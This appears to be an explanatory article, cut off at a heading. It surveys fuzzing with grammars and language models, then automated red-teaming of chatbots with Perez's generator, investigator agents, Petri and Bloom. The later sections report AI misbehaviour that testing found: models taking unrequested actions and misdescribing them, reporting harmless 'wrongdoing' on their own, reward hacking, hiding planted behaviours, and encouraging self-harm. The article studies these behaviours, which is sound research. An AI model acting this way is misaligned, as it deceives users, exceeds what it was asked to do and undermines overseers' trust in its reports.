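Inverted sampling triggered the most exceptions in total, but only two distinct ones. The short run probably reduced that number, since an exception that occurs in 0.23% of files has about a 42% chance of appearing in a set of 240 files. Common sampling also had an advantage because it produced more than six times as much text. Kirschner and Soremekun's own tool, FDLoop, relearns the probabilities from its best input after each round, and it found 14 distinct exceptions when set to search for exceptions.

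In their worked example, inversion finds a bug while executing less code. A function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers fails with a division by zero if the second number is 0 and the first is not. The eight sample inputs contain mostly numbers of two or more digits. Under the probabilities learned from them, about 0.4% of common inputs would trigger the failure, compared with about 11% after inversion. The four inverted inputs that Kirschner and Soremekun print find the bug while executing 36% of the function, whereas the four common inputs miss it despite executing 82%.

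### Learning from inputs that failed

If the samples are inputs that once caused a failure, common sampling produces similar inputs, which helps a developer check whether a fix for the bug is complete. Soremekun and colleagues ran the programs on 10,853 files from GitHub and collected 15 exceptions. For each exception, they learned probabilities from at most five of the files that caused it and generated 100,000 new files.

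This reproduced all 15 exceptions, whereas the same grammar with equal probabilities reproduced none. On average, 18% of the new files triggered the exception in question, but that average is misleading because two exceptions occurred in every file and nine occurred in fewer than 1%. The new files also triggered exceptions that the original failing files had not.

All these methods need a grammar. Pavese and colleagues estimate that preparing one takes a day or two if the software already includes a formal grammar, and possibly weeks if it does not. Such a grammar also cannot express requirements that link distant parts of an input, such as a checksum or a reference to something defined earlier.

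### Programs written by a pretrained model

Such requirements are a particular problem for deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Their inputs are Python programs that operate on tensors (arrays of numbers), and most operations fail unless the tensors' shapes fit together. Public code contains many programs that get this right. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents TitanFuzz, a fuzzer that uses a language model trained on such code and needs no grammar or further training.

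TitanFuzz works through the library one function at a time. It first samples 25 programs from Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, prompting it to import the library, create input data and call the function. It then blanks out parts of these programs, such as a function's arguments or the lines before the call, and has a smaller model called InCoder fill the gaps. It favours programs that chain many different library calls. It flags a possible bug when a program crashes or gives different results on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor.

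TitanFuzz executed 20.98% of PyTorch's lines and 39.97% of TensorFlow's. The best earlier fuzzer in the comparison, DeepREL, covered 13.91% and 30.65%. Almost all of TitanFuzz's coverage came from Codex's original programs, which reached 19.89% and 38.35% before InCoder changed them.

TitanFuzz found 65 bugs, of which developers confirmed 53, including 41 that were new. Only 10 of the confirmed bugs came from Codex's programs as first written. The altered programs added little coverage but exposed most of the bugs, perhaps because they ran familiar code with less familiar values and combinations.

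### Priming the model with old bugs

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, argue that programs sampled in this way are too ordinary, because developers have already run a great deal of similar code on these libraries. Their fuzzer, FuzzGPT, builds on an older fuzzing idea that programs which exposed bugs before contain ingredients likely to expose more.

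The team collected 1,750 bug-triggering snippets for PyTorch and 633 for TensorFlow from public bug reports and proposed fixes. Codex labelled each snippet with the function probably at fault. FuzzGPT can use the snippets in three ways:

- *Few-shot prompting* shows Codex six old bugs, each with a function name, a short description and the code. Codex then describes a possible bug in a new function and writes a program to trigger it.
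- *Completion* gives Codex the beginning of an old bug-triggering program and asks it to finish the program using a new function.
- *Fine-tuning* trains a smaller open model, CodeGen, on all the snippets for one library.

Each version normally generates 100 programs per function. The table gives the share of each library's lines that they executed.

| Method | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
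| TitanFuzz, 25 sampled programs per function, unaltered | 19.89% | 38.35% |
| TitanFuzz, complete | 20.98% | 39.97% |
| FuzzGPT, few-shot, 25 programs per function | 28.45% | 48.36% |
| FuzzGPT, few-shot | 31.20% | 54.37% |
| FuzzGPT, completion | 33.72% | 46.83% |
| FuzzGPT, fine-tuning | 32.12% | 46.70% |

FuzzGPT's few-shot version found 76 bugs. Developers confirmed 61, and 49 of those were new. TitanFuzz could find only 11 of the 49, even with FuzzGPT's oracles, which also check how the library computes gradients. Rerunning the old snippets with the same oracles found just two, so FuzzGPT did more than rediscover old failures.

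An old example helped FuzzGPT find one of the new bugs. The example, a snippet in the prompt, had crashed PyTorch using a tensor with a dimension of size zero. FuzzGPT passed a similar tensor to PixelShuffle, a function for rearranging image data, and PyTorch crashed while computing gradients. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority and fixed it immediately.

### Separating priming from plain sampling

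FuzzGPT differs from TitanFuzz in more than the old bugs in its prompts. It sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while TitanFuzz sampled from Codex at 0.4, and their prompts differed in other ways too. Deng and colleagues therefore give more useful evidence in smaller tests on 50 PyTorch functions, where they varied the prompt within FuzzGPT.

The few-shot version had by far the lowest coverage when its prompt contained no examples. Coverage rose steeply with more examples, then began to fall, possibly because too many examples narrow what the model writes. This test does not isolate the effect of unusual code, because examples also show Codex what kind of answer to give. That would explain why the version without examples also produced the fewest valid programs.

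The test of the completion version is cleaner. When Codex was given part of an old bug-triggering program, its output executed 25,893 lines, 13% more than the 22,917 executed when the prompt contained only a description in words. This happened even though the share of valid programs fell from 10.17% to 6.86%. Some of the extra lines may have been executed because of the old code kept in each program, rather than the code Codex added.

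Simply asking for unusual programs achieved much less. Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT for typical uses of each function, then tried five requests for something creative, unconventional or strange. The best of these raised coverage by 3%. Asking for "a very strange way" to use the function slightly lowered coverage and cut the share of valid programs from 55% to 36%. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) tested a related approach, showing a model its earlier attempts and requiring something different. This had little effect on bug finding, though it helped with some other tasks.

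### The cost in valid inputs

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get less likely inputs, but it adds randomness everywhere, even where only one continuation is legal. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measured the effect on Python programming problems by giving a model 100 attempts at each. The share of problems solved at least once peaked at 91% at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0, where the model no longer reliably wrote valid code. Even at the peak, the correct programs had less varied structures than those from a model trained to avoid repeating itself.

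The gain in variety from a higher temperature can also be small. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026) used language models to make altered versions of engineering models. From the lowest temperature tested to the highest, the share of duplicates fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%, while the share that compiled fell from 73.6% to 70.0%.

Inverting the probabilities in a grammar keeps the syntax valid because the fuzzer can choose only legal alternatives. Doing the same with a character-level model would make most inputs invalid, because the least likely next character is usually one that the format forbids. SampleFuzz used the least likely character at only some positions, and about a third of its files still failed. But a grammar guarantees only valid syntax, so a JavaScript program generated by inversion can still fail because it refers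 to a variable that does not exist.

Priming with past failures changes the probabilities of whole patterns, so the model can combine an odd tensor shape with otherwise sensible code. It doesn't guarantee valid programs, and many fail. Deng and colleagues count a program as valid if it runs without an exception and calls the intended function. By that measure, 27% of the few-shot version's distinct PyTorch programs were valid, compared with 6% of the completion version's. About 59% of TitanFuzz's sampled programs were valid in a test on 100 functions. The completion version still had the highest PyTorch coverage, partly because invalid programs can execute error-handling code.

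Priming also depends on a good record of past bugs. The completion version did relatively worse on TensorFlow, where it had 633 snippets for 3,316 functions. Any pretrained model has a similar problem with new languages. *LLMs are All You Need?* (2025) gives the example of MOJO, for which little or no training code exists. Examples can also make the output more repetitive. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* found that prompts with three examples led to more duplicate answers, and that runs with more duplicates generally reached less code. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) still lists redundant inputs among the main problems of fuzzing with language models.

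Some newer fuzzers avoid much of the loss in validity by using the language model less often. In *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), the model annotates the seed files once, before fuzzing begins, and the fuzzer then alters them without using the model. On average, 96% of the altered inputs are valid. Liang and colleagues describe other tools in which the model writes a program that generates inputs, so one response from the model can supply many tests.

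## Does a good generator still need coverage feedback?

How much coverage feedback helps a fuzzer depends on how much of the input format its generator already captures. In Vikram's experiments on seven Java libraries, coverage feedback raised branch coverage by an average of 40% when people had written the generator, but by an average of at most 2% when a coding agent had written it. For fuzzers in which a language model writes each test input, the most direct test of coverage feedback found gains of 1% to 10%.

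### Building on inputs that reach new code

Coverage-guided fuzzing, the method that American Fuzzy Lop made popular, works in these steps:

1. Put one or more seeds into a pool.
2. Choose an input from the pool, usually favouring inputs whose altered copies have reached new code before.
3. Alter it at random.
4. Run the program on the altered input. The tester has added instructions to the program that record which branches each run takes.
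5. If the run took a branch that no input in the pool had taken, add the altered input to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose a decompression program requires every file to begin with "BZh", as BZip2 files do, and checks the letters one at a time. Three random bytes would match about once in 17 million attempts (256³). A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the letters separately. If each attempt replaces a randomly chosen one of the three bytes with a random value, it takes about 3 × 256, or 768, attempts to get the "B" in place. The program then goes on to the second check, which is a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the input. If the fuzzer always builds on the latest input it kept, the "Z" and the "h" take about 768 more attempts each, or roughly 2,300 in all.

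This works only if partly correct inputs take different branches. If the program compared all three letters in one step, an input with one correct letter would take the same branch as an input with none, and the fuzzer would discard it.

Zest, a fuzzer for Java programs, alters a generator's random choices instead of the finished input, so the text stays well-formed. The generator reads each choice, such as how many functions to write, from a string of bytes, and Zest changes those bytes. But changing a byte that controls an early choice can change almost everything after it, so the new input may have little in common with the original input that reached new code.

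### Feedback when a language model writes the inputs

A language model that samples repeatedly from one fixed prompt produces many similar inputs. *Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) reduces this repetition without measuring coverage. Its fuzzer has GPT-4 summarise the documentation of the program under test into four candidate prompts, generates 30 inputs from each, and keeps the prompt that gives the largest number of distinct valid inputs. StarCoder, a smaller code-writing model, then writes tests in batches, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. After each batch, the fuzzer adds a randomly chosen valid input to the prompt, along with a randomly chosen instruction to mutate that input, write an equivalent one or write something new.

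Xia and colleagues tested what this loop adds by removing parts of it and generating 10,000 inputs with each version, repeating the test four times. The table shows how many lines of the program under test each version's inputs covered.

| Input language | Fixed prompt | Earlier input added | Full loop | Gain from full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 143,349 | 182,530 | 185,491 | 29.4% |
| C++ | 190,288 | 190,318 | 193,845 | 1.9% |
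| SMT2 (logic formulas) | 50,089 | 51,496 | 53,069 | 5.9% |
| Go | 35,839 | 36,732 | 37,981 | 6.0% |
| Java | 15,444 | 15,838 | 16,209 | 5.0% |
| Python, for the quantum computing library Qiskit | 32,663 | 32,691 | 33,913 | 3.8% |

On average, the share of repeated inputs fell from 8.0% with the fixed prompt to 4.7% with the full loop. More variety may not be the only reason coverage rose. Fuzz4All adds only valid inputs to the prompt, so the loop also gives the model examples of valid inputs. For logic formulas, the share of valid inputs rose from 18% to 50%.

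In 24-hour runs, Fuzz4All covered more code than the best established fuzzer on all six targets, by 36.8% on average, while producing 43% fewer inputs. Two of the fuzzers it beat, GrayC for C and go-fuzz for Go, use coverage feedback. So a strong generator without coverage feedback can beat a weaker one that has it, but this comparison doesn't show whether adding feedback would improve the strong generator.

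Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested this with FunFuzz, which adds coverage feedback to a similar loop. FunFuzz scores each program by how many lines of the compiler it executes for the first time. It chooses an example for the next prompt using a softmax over these scores, and lowers the temperature during the run to increasingly favour the highest-scoring programs. FunFuzz normally runs five searches in parallel, each with its own starting topic and coverage record. Every three hours, it copies some of the best programs from the stronger searches into the weaker ones.

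Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran FunFuzz and Fuzz4All with the same code-writing model. They also tested Kitten, which uses no language model and alters programs from compiler test suites. The table shows how many lines of each compiler the fuzzers covered in 24 hours, averaged over three runs.

| Fuzzer | GCC, C | Clang, C | GCC, C++ | Clang, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All | 292,872 | 597,822 | 254,298 | 697,519 |
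| Five separate copies of Fuzz4All | 257,593 | 595,161 | 293,708 | 706,185 |
| Kitten | 316,900 | 620,312 | Not tested | Not tested |
| FunFuzz, one search | 303,193 | 623,560 | 323,145 | 722,324 |
| FunFuzz, five searches | 329,905 | 634,091 | 333,254 | 727,964 |
| FunFuzz, starting from Kitten's seeds | 372,275 | 653,402 | Not tested | Not tested |

FunFuzz with five searches covered between 4% and 31% more lines than Fuzz4All. The largest gain, for C++ on GCC, came partly from testing more programs, about 226,000 compared with about 92,000 for Fuzz4All. When both tested the same number of C++ programs, FunFuzz led by 14.1% on GCC and 1.5% on Clang. For C, it led by 12.1% on GCC and 5.8% on Clang.

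FunFuzz also differs from Fuzz4All in its prompts and its parallel searches, so these leads do not isolate the effect of coverage feedback. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a set of three-hour runs that varied only how FunFuzz chose its examples. Choosing them by coverage instead of at random raised coverage for C by 9.9% on GCC and 3.8% on Clang, and for C++ by 2.3% and 1.0%. Feedback still appears to help a language model that samples each input, but the gain was small in three of the four cases.

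For C, more coverage did not always mean more bugs. FunFuzz covered more of Clang than Kitten did, but found 24 distinct failures to Kitten's 26. In GCC, FunFuzz found 14, compared with 9 for Kitten and 5 for Fuzz4All.

Adding a language model to an existing coverage-guided fuzzer has been less successful. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* tried this with AFL++ and found that no reasoning model without further training consistently beat traditional fuzzers at altering inputs.

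### Having the model write a generator

Sampling every input from a language model is slow. Fuzz4All produced about 32,000 Java programs in 24 hours, while Hephaestus, an established fuzzer for Java compilers, produced 728,000. A tester can instead have the model write a program that generates inputs, then run that program without the model.

Vikram's system, Gentoo, gives this job to a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. The agent reads the source code of the library under test, writes a generator, tries it out in two-minute fuzzing sessions and revises it, for up to an hour in total. Vikram tested three versions of Gentoo, using Claude Opus 4.5, at an average cost of $7.54 to $12.84 per generator. The finished generators are fast. For Rhino, the JavaScript engine, the slowest version averaged 57 inputs a second, or about 600,000 in a three-hour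 run.

Vikram compared these generators with human-written ones from earlier research. On six of the seven libraries, at least one version of Gentoo covered more branches, and the difference was statistically significant on four. On Rhino, the best version covered 31% more branches. Its generator produced labelled statements, destructuring and other constructs that the human-written generator never did. The agent had found them by looking in Rhino's source code for parts of the parser that inputs rarely reach.

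Vikram then ran every generator with random choices and with Zest's coverage guidance. Guidance significantly improved the human-written generators on all seven libraries, by 3% to 229%. It typically improved the agent's generators by less than 3%, and the difference was never significant. The average changes for the three versions were −0.1%, 0.8% and 2.0%.

The 229% gain came on a BZip2 decompressor. The human-written generator for it produced only random bytes, so the fuzzer had to discover the "BZh" header and everything after it. The agent's generator wrote the header and the compression tables. Vikram concludes that coverage guidance adds little once a generator contains this kind of knowledge.

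This explanation fits the results for BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java files, less well. The agent's generators covered 54% fewer branches than the human-written one. They assembled files byte by byte without using BCEL's own tools for building them, so BCEL rejected many of the files early. These generators had plenty of room to improve, yet coverage guidance did not significantly help them either. Zest may work poorly with some complicated generators, since changing one early choice can alter the whole input. The agent also wrote a new generator for each of the five repetitions, and differences between those generators would make a small gain harder to detect.

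The agent also received coverage feedback earlier, while it was writing the generator. All three versions gave the agent statistics from its trial runs, and two also showed it which branches its inputs took at important conditions. In the ChocoPy compiler, for instance, 822 inputs reached a type check for the plus sign, but only 24 took the branch for joining lists with different element types. With these detailed reports, later drafts covered more code than the first draft in 74% of runs. The version without them reached similar final coverage, so the agent may have needed only the basic statistics and its own reading of the code.

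*ELFuzz* (2025) also applies feedback to the generator. A language model rewrites and combines generator programs, and the system keeps those that improve coverage. *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) builds a set of seeds without running the program under test. One language model writes each test and another predicts whether it would reach new code. On the FixEval benchmark, this gave 10.71% higher coverage with 42.1% fewer tests than existing methods in the same time.

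A generator program of this kind is a heuristic sampler whose fixed rules come from what a language model has learned, so it reuses the model's knowledge with little compute. But unlike a language model sampled without truncation, it can generate only what its rules allow. For example, one of the agent's ChocoPy generators made every method return a simple constant, which guaranteed the correct type but reduced variety. On ChocoPy, even the best version of Gentoo covered only 2% more branches than the human-written generator.

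### Comparing fuzzers fairly

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) found problems in the experiments of all 32 papers they examined for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, the standard work on comparing fuzzers. To see whether such problems matter, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) with AFLFast, a modified version of AFL.

Comparing fuzzers on single runs proved unreliable. On one program, an AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and an AFLFast run found about 800, but across 30 runs the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each experiment and using a statistical test.

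The number of runs limits what a significance test can show. Researchers often use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the runs together, and usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With three runs of each fuzzer, the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. With five runs of each, the minimum is about 0.008. The FunFuzz experiments used three runs, while the main Fuzz4All and Gentoo experiments used five. Five may be enough to rank fuzzers, since *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* found that cutting the runs from 20 to five barely changed its results.

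Short runs can also mislead. After 13 hours on an image converter, AFL had found no crashes and AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, the totals were 39 and 52. Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours, but for one program in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, even 47 hours was too short. Vikram's runs lasted three hours, so coverage guidance might have added more to the agent's generators in a longer test.

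The choice of seeds can matter more than the choice of fuzzer. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in one program when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small set of real files. FunFuzz covered 13% more of GCC when it started from Kitten's seeds, but it also tested nearly twice as many programs in that run.

Counts of "unique" crashes can greatly exaggerate the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues traced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had counted as unique to nine bug fixes. Grouping crashes by their stack trace, the list of functions active when the program failed, was more accurate but still overcounted. FunFuzz's failure counts rely partly on stack traces, but developers have confirmed 80 of its 119 reported failures, which is better evidence than the grouping alone.

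A comparison also needs to count the time and computing that the model requires. Fuzz4All's 24 hours included the time spent choosing a prompt, but Fuzz4All used a graphics processor to run its language model. Vikram's three-hour runs didn't count the agent's writing time or the time people had spent on the older generators. If a fuzzer needs a network trained for each new program, its budget should include that training.

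Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) re-evaluated NEUZZ and similar fuzzers, which train a neural network to predict which branches an input will take, then use it to choose which bytes to change. They could not reproduce the original performance claims, and found that the best ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers did better with less computing power. She and colleagues, who developed NEUZZ, dispute this re-evaluation. But *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program Smoothing Based Fuzzing*, a separate study of 28 open-source projects, also found that the coverage of NEUZZ and a related fuzzer could be unstable. These fuzzers use a network to guide mutation, so the dispute does not settle whether sampling inputs from a trained model is worthwhile.

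As of late 2026, AI systems also find software bugs without fuzzing. Coding agents read source code for likely mistakes, then write and run tests to check whether those are real bugs.

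## What happens when one language model writes the test prompts for another?

A language model can find thousands of failures in another model by writing ordinary questions. Training it to look for failures makes it succeed more often, but it then tends to repeat much the same question. Perez and colleagues measured both effects in 2022. Their study is the closest early counterpart to fuzzing with a trained input model.

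### A chatbot questioned by its own network

The target model was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gopher continues text, so the team put a hand-written introduction before each conversation to make it reply as a chatbot. The generator was also Gopher, with a different opening text. Perez and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the generator has learned the same things as the target. For example, it may generate a request for an organisation's email address that the chatbot has memorised.

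The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher. The team trained it on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, and it estimated the probability that a reply was offensive. A reply counted as a failure if that probability was at least 0.5. The judge agreed with the human labels 84.5% of the time, so the failure counts are approximate.

### Four ways to write the questions

In *zero-shot sampling*, the generator continues the text "List of questions to ask someone:", with no instruction to find questions that provoke offensive replies. The team sampled until they had 500,000 different questions, and the chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The counterpart in fuzzing is plain sampling from a trained model, as in Sample for PDF objects or the first stage of TitanFuzz. The opening text determines what kind of input the model writes, as a collection of sample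 files does for a smaller network.

*Few-shot sampling* adds five of those questions to the list before the generator continues it. The team drew them at random with weights proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 has about 3,000 times the weight of one with r = 0.1. FuzzGPT also puts past successes in the prompt. FunFuzz picks its examples with a similar formula, but scores them by how much new code they cover.

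*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the generator on 90% of the zero-shot questions that caused failures, with only one pass through them to keep the output varied. FuzzGPT also fine-tuned its generator on old bugs, and Soremekun and colleagues similarly learned a grammar's probabilities from files that had caused an exception.

*Reinforcement learning* starts from the fine-tuned generator. The generator writes a question, the chatbot replies, and training makes questions with high rewards more likely. The reward is −log(1 − r), which is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. The team also penalized the generator for moving far from its starting probabilities, and tried three penalty strengths. FDLoop, which also learns from its own results, is the most similar of the fuzzers described earlier.

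The table compares the four methods with questions that people wrote to provoke chatbots. Self-BLEU measures how closely each question's wording matches that of other questions from the same source, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
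| Few-shot sampling | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

### Success rate and diversity

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the generator's questions contained the word "invisible". Most asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Fewer than half of all the questions drew an offensive reply, so all of those replies could in principle have come from this one pattern.

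The zero-shot questions made the chatbot fail far less often, but Perez and colleagues learned more about the chatbot from them. They sorted the 18,444 questions that caused failures into 100 groups with similar wording and found several distinct weaknesses. For instance, the chatbot went along with questions that assumed something unethical and gave crude answers to questions about embarrassing moments. Each weakness suggests a different repair. As with crashes in fuzzing, there are far fewer separate faults than failing inputs.

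The generator narrowed because its reward is as high for the thousandth question about invisibility as for the first. Coverage guidance gives no reward for repeating a discovery. The penalty in reinforcement learning slows the narrowing by keeping the generator near its starting point, but it does not reward new kinds of failure. Other methods do, including those that keep an archive of different successful prompts.

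The success rate can rise without the wording becoming less varied. Replacing the 0.1 in the formula with a smaller number makes few-shot sampling favour past successes more strongly. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, reducing this number from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of offensive replies from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed at about 33. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Self-BLEU does not measure this change because it compares only wording. Rude questions are still worth testing, but they reveal less about what a polite user would encounter. Reinforcement learning tells us more about polite use than its repetitiveness suggests, because about four-fifths of its questions were inoffensive.

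Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with much smaller public models. They used GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, to generate questions for the chatbot BlenderBot. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time and few-shot questions 14.7%. The team then applied reinforcement learning to two generators, one fine-tuned on the zero-shot failures and the other on the few-shot failures. The first reached 4.15%, with a Self-BLEU of 38.8. The second reached 68.91%, with a Self-BLEU of 59.5, and the same sexual word appeared in 83% of its lines. That word was already common in the few-shot questions, so the later training amplified a bias that the examples had introduced.

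### Looking for other failures

Perez and colleagues could look for a different failure by changing the opening text or the oracle. They searched the replies to the same 500,000 questions for 13-word runs that also appeared in Gopher's training data, and found them in 1,709 replies. They also had the generator write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. Of the chatbot's replies, 3,206 contained one, and some of these were real numbers that the chatbot gave as its own. The same test for home addresses produced one match, which appeared to be made up.

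A grammar-based fuzzer would need new rules for each of these searches, but the team usually needed only a few minutes to find a suitable opening sentence. They also let the generator hold whole conversations with the chatbot. When the generator tried to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, so testing with single questions would have missed some failures.

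### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a generator they call an investigator. The tester gives it a piece of text or a description of a behaviour, and it writes a prompt likely to elicit that text or behaviour from the target model. Testers can therefore use one trained investigator for thousands of different behaviours.

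The training has four steps:

1. Give the target model a large number of ordinary prompts and record its answers.
2. Fine-tune the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the prompt from the answer.
3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each desired answer, and train it to prefer those that make the answer more probable.
4. Repeat the third step with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

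Without the last step, some investigators learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the desired text. This works, but reveals almost nothing about the target. The last step replaces the reward with

log P(answer | prompt) − λ × log P(prompt | answer)

The first probability comes from the target model and the second from the earlier investigators. In one experiment λ was 0.5. Suppose two prompts are equally good at producing an answer, but the earlier investigators were 1,000 times as likely to write the first. The second prompt then scores higher by 0.5 × log 1,000, or about 3.5, the same increase as if it made the answer 32 times as probable. Like coverage feedback, this rewards inputs for differing from earlier ones, but it compares the prompts themselves rather than the target's behavior on them.

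Li and colleagues first tested this on 4,096 passages that the target, Llama 3.1 8B, had written itself. A single round of training without the penalty improved the average score for producing the passage from −1.23 to −0.92, where zero is perfect, but cut the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining four rounds raised the entropy to 1.43, with a worse average score of −1.15. However, the best of several prompts from the combined investigator scored −0.53, against −0.62 for the single round, so the added variety helps a tester who can try several prompts.

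They then looked for false answers, using 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions. For the belief that the colour red angers bulls, the investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the animal, and the target replied that the colour of the cape stimulates the bull's instinct to charge. Counting the best of 25 prompts for each misconception, the full method elicited 85% of them. Fine-tuning alone reached 82%, so most of the success came from learning to predict prompts from the target's responses. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds elicited 93%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that different strategies suit different misconceptions, but some of the gain would come from having three times as many attempts.

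Rare behaviours are harder to train for. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 10,000, an investigator that tries 100 prompts once each has about a 1% chance of earning any reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab that took part in the investigator work, address this by sampling from a separate proposal model. They explain in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that this gives a smoother reward and a lower bound on how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes agents trained this way to write realistic prompts for open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One agent found a conversation in which a Qwen model encouraged a distressed user to self-harm.

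### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for exploring how a model behaves. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to test, which the target model never sees. A generator model called the auditor reads the instruction, plans a scenario and plays every part except the target's, writing the user's messages and inventing tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge then scores the whole conversation for deception, flattery and other behaviours.

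Petri therefore samples conversations without training any model. The auditor adapts to the target's replies within one conversation, but people still choose the situations, much as they choose the seed files for a mutation fuzzer. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. In some conversations, the models worked as agents in fictional organisations whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some tried to report the organisation even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or clean water in the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

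Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of instructions to 181 and tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misdescribing it. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a behaviour's average score depends on how many of the instructions could provoke it, which is largely arbitrary. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of AI developers. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full default audit now uses more than 170 instructions, with up to 30 turns each.

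Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced a companion tool, *Bloom*, that measures one behaviour at a time. A language model reads a description of the behaviour, writes a set of scenarios that might bring it out, and plays each one out with the target model. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The rate is an average over many scenarios, so it differs from the elicitation probability of a single prompt.

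Bloom has a setting for variety. At 0.2, 50 tests consist of ten scenarios with five versions of each. A tester can choose to cover many situations or examine a few closely, whereas in the Gopher experiment the generator's prompts became less varied without the tester choosing that.

To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues compared a model told to behave in a particular odd way with the same model without that instruction. Bloom separated the two for nine of ten behaviours. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show just as often. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a harder test of such tools, with 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. Planted behaviours help because nobody knows how many failures an ordinary model has.

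Skapars and Manino (2026) argue in *BLOOM-WILT* that Bloom finds too few failures because it does not adapt its search to the target model. They tested this on a small Qwen model, using 100 scenarios that might lead it to encourage self-harm. With one conversation per scenario, the judge's average score was 23.5% of the maximum. Keeping the highest-scoring of several conversations raised the average to 51.0%. When the auditor could revise its approach using earlier scores, with about the same amount of computation, the average reached 66.2%. More than half of the total gain therefore came from trying again, so a comparison of two elicitation methods has to give both the same number of attempts or the same computing time.

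### The auditor affects the score

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit tools of the trade* that Petri's results can change greatly depending on the material the auditor receives. They tested coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They used four pairings of auditor and target and ran 20 audits for each combination of pairing and material.

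Giving the auditor a real software project to draw on lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two pairings already scored near the minimum. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase, so the auditor seems to have gained more from a clear description of what to look for than from evidence about the target. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study, flattery and compliance with harmful instructions.

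Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect in Bloom. One of their planted behaviours was a tone that grew more and more enthusiastic. The altered model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one when other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A low score may therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor tested it badly.

### No parser rejects a bad prompt

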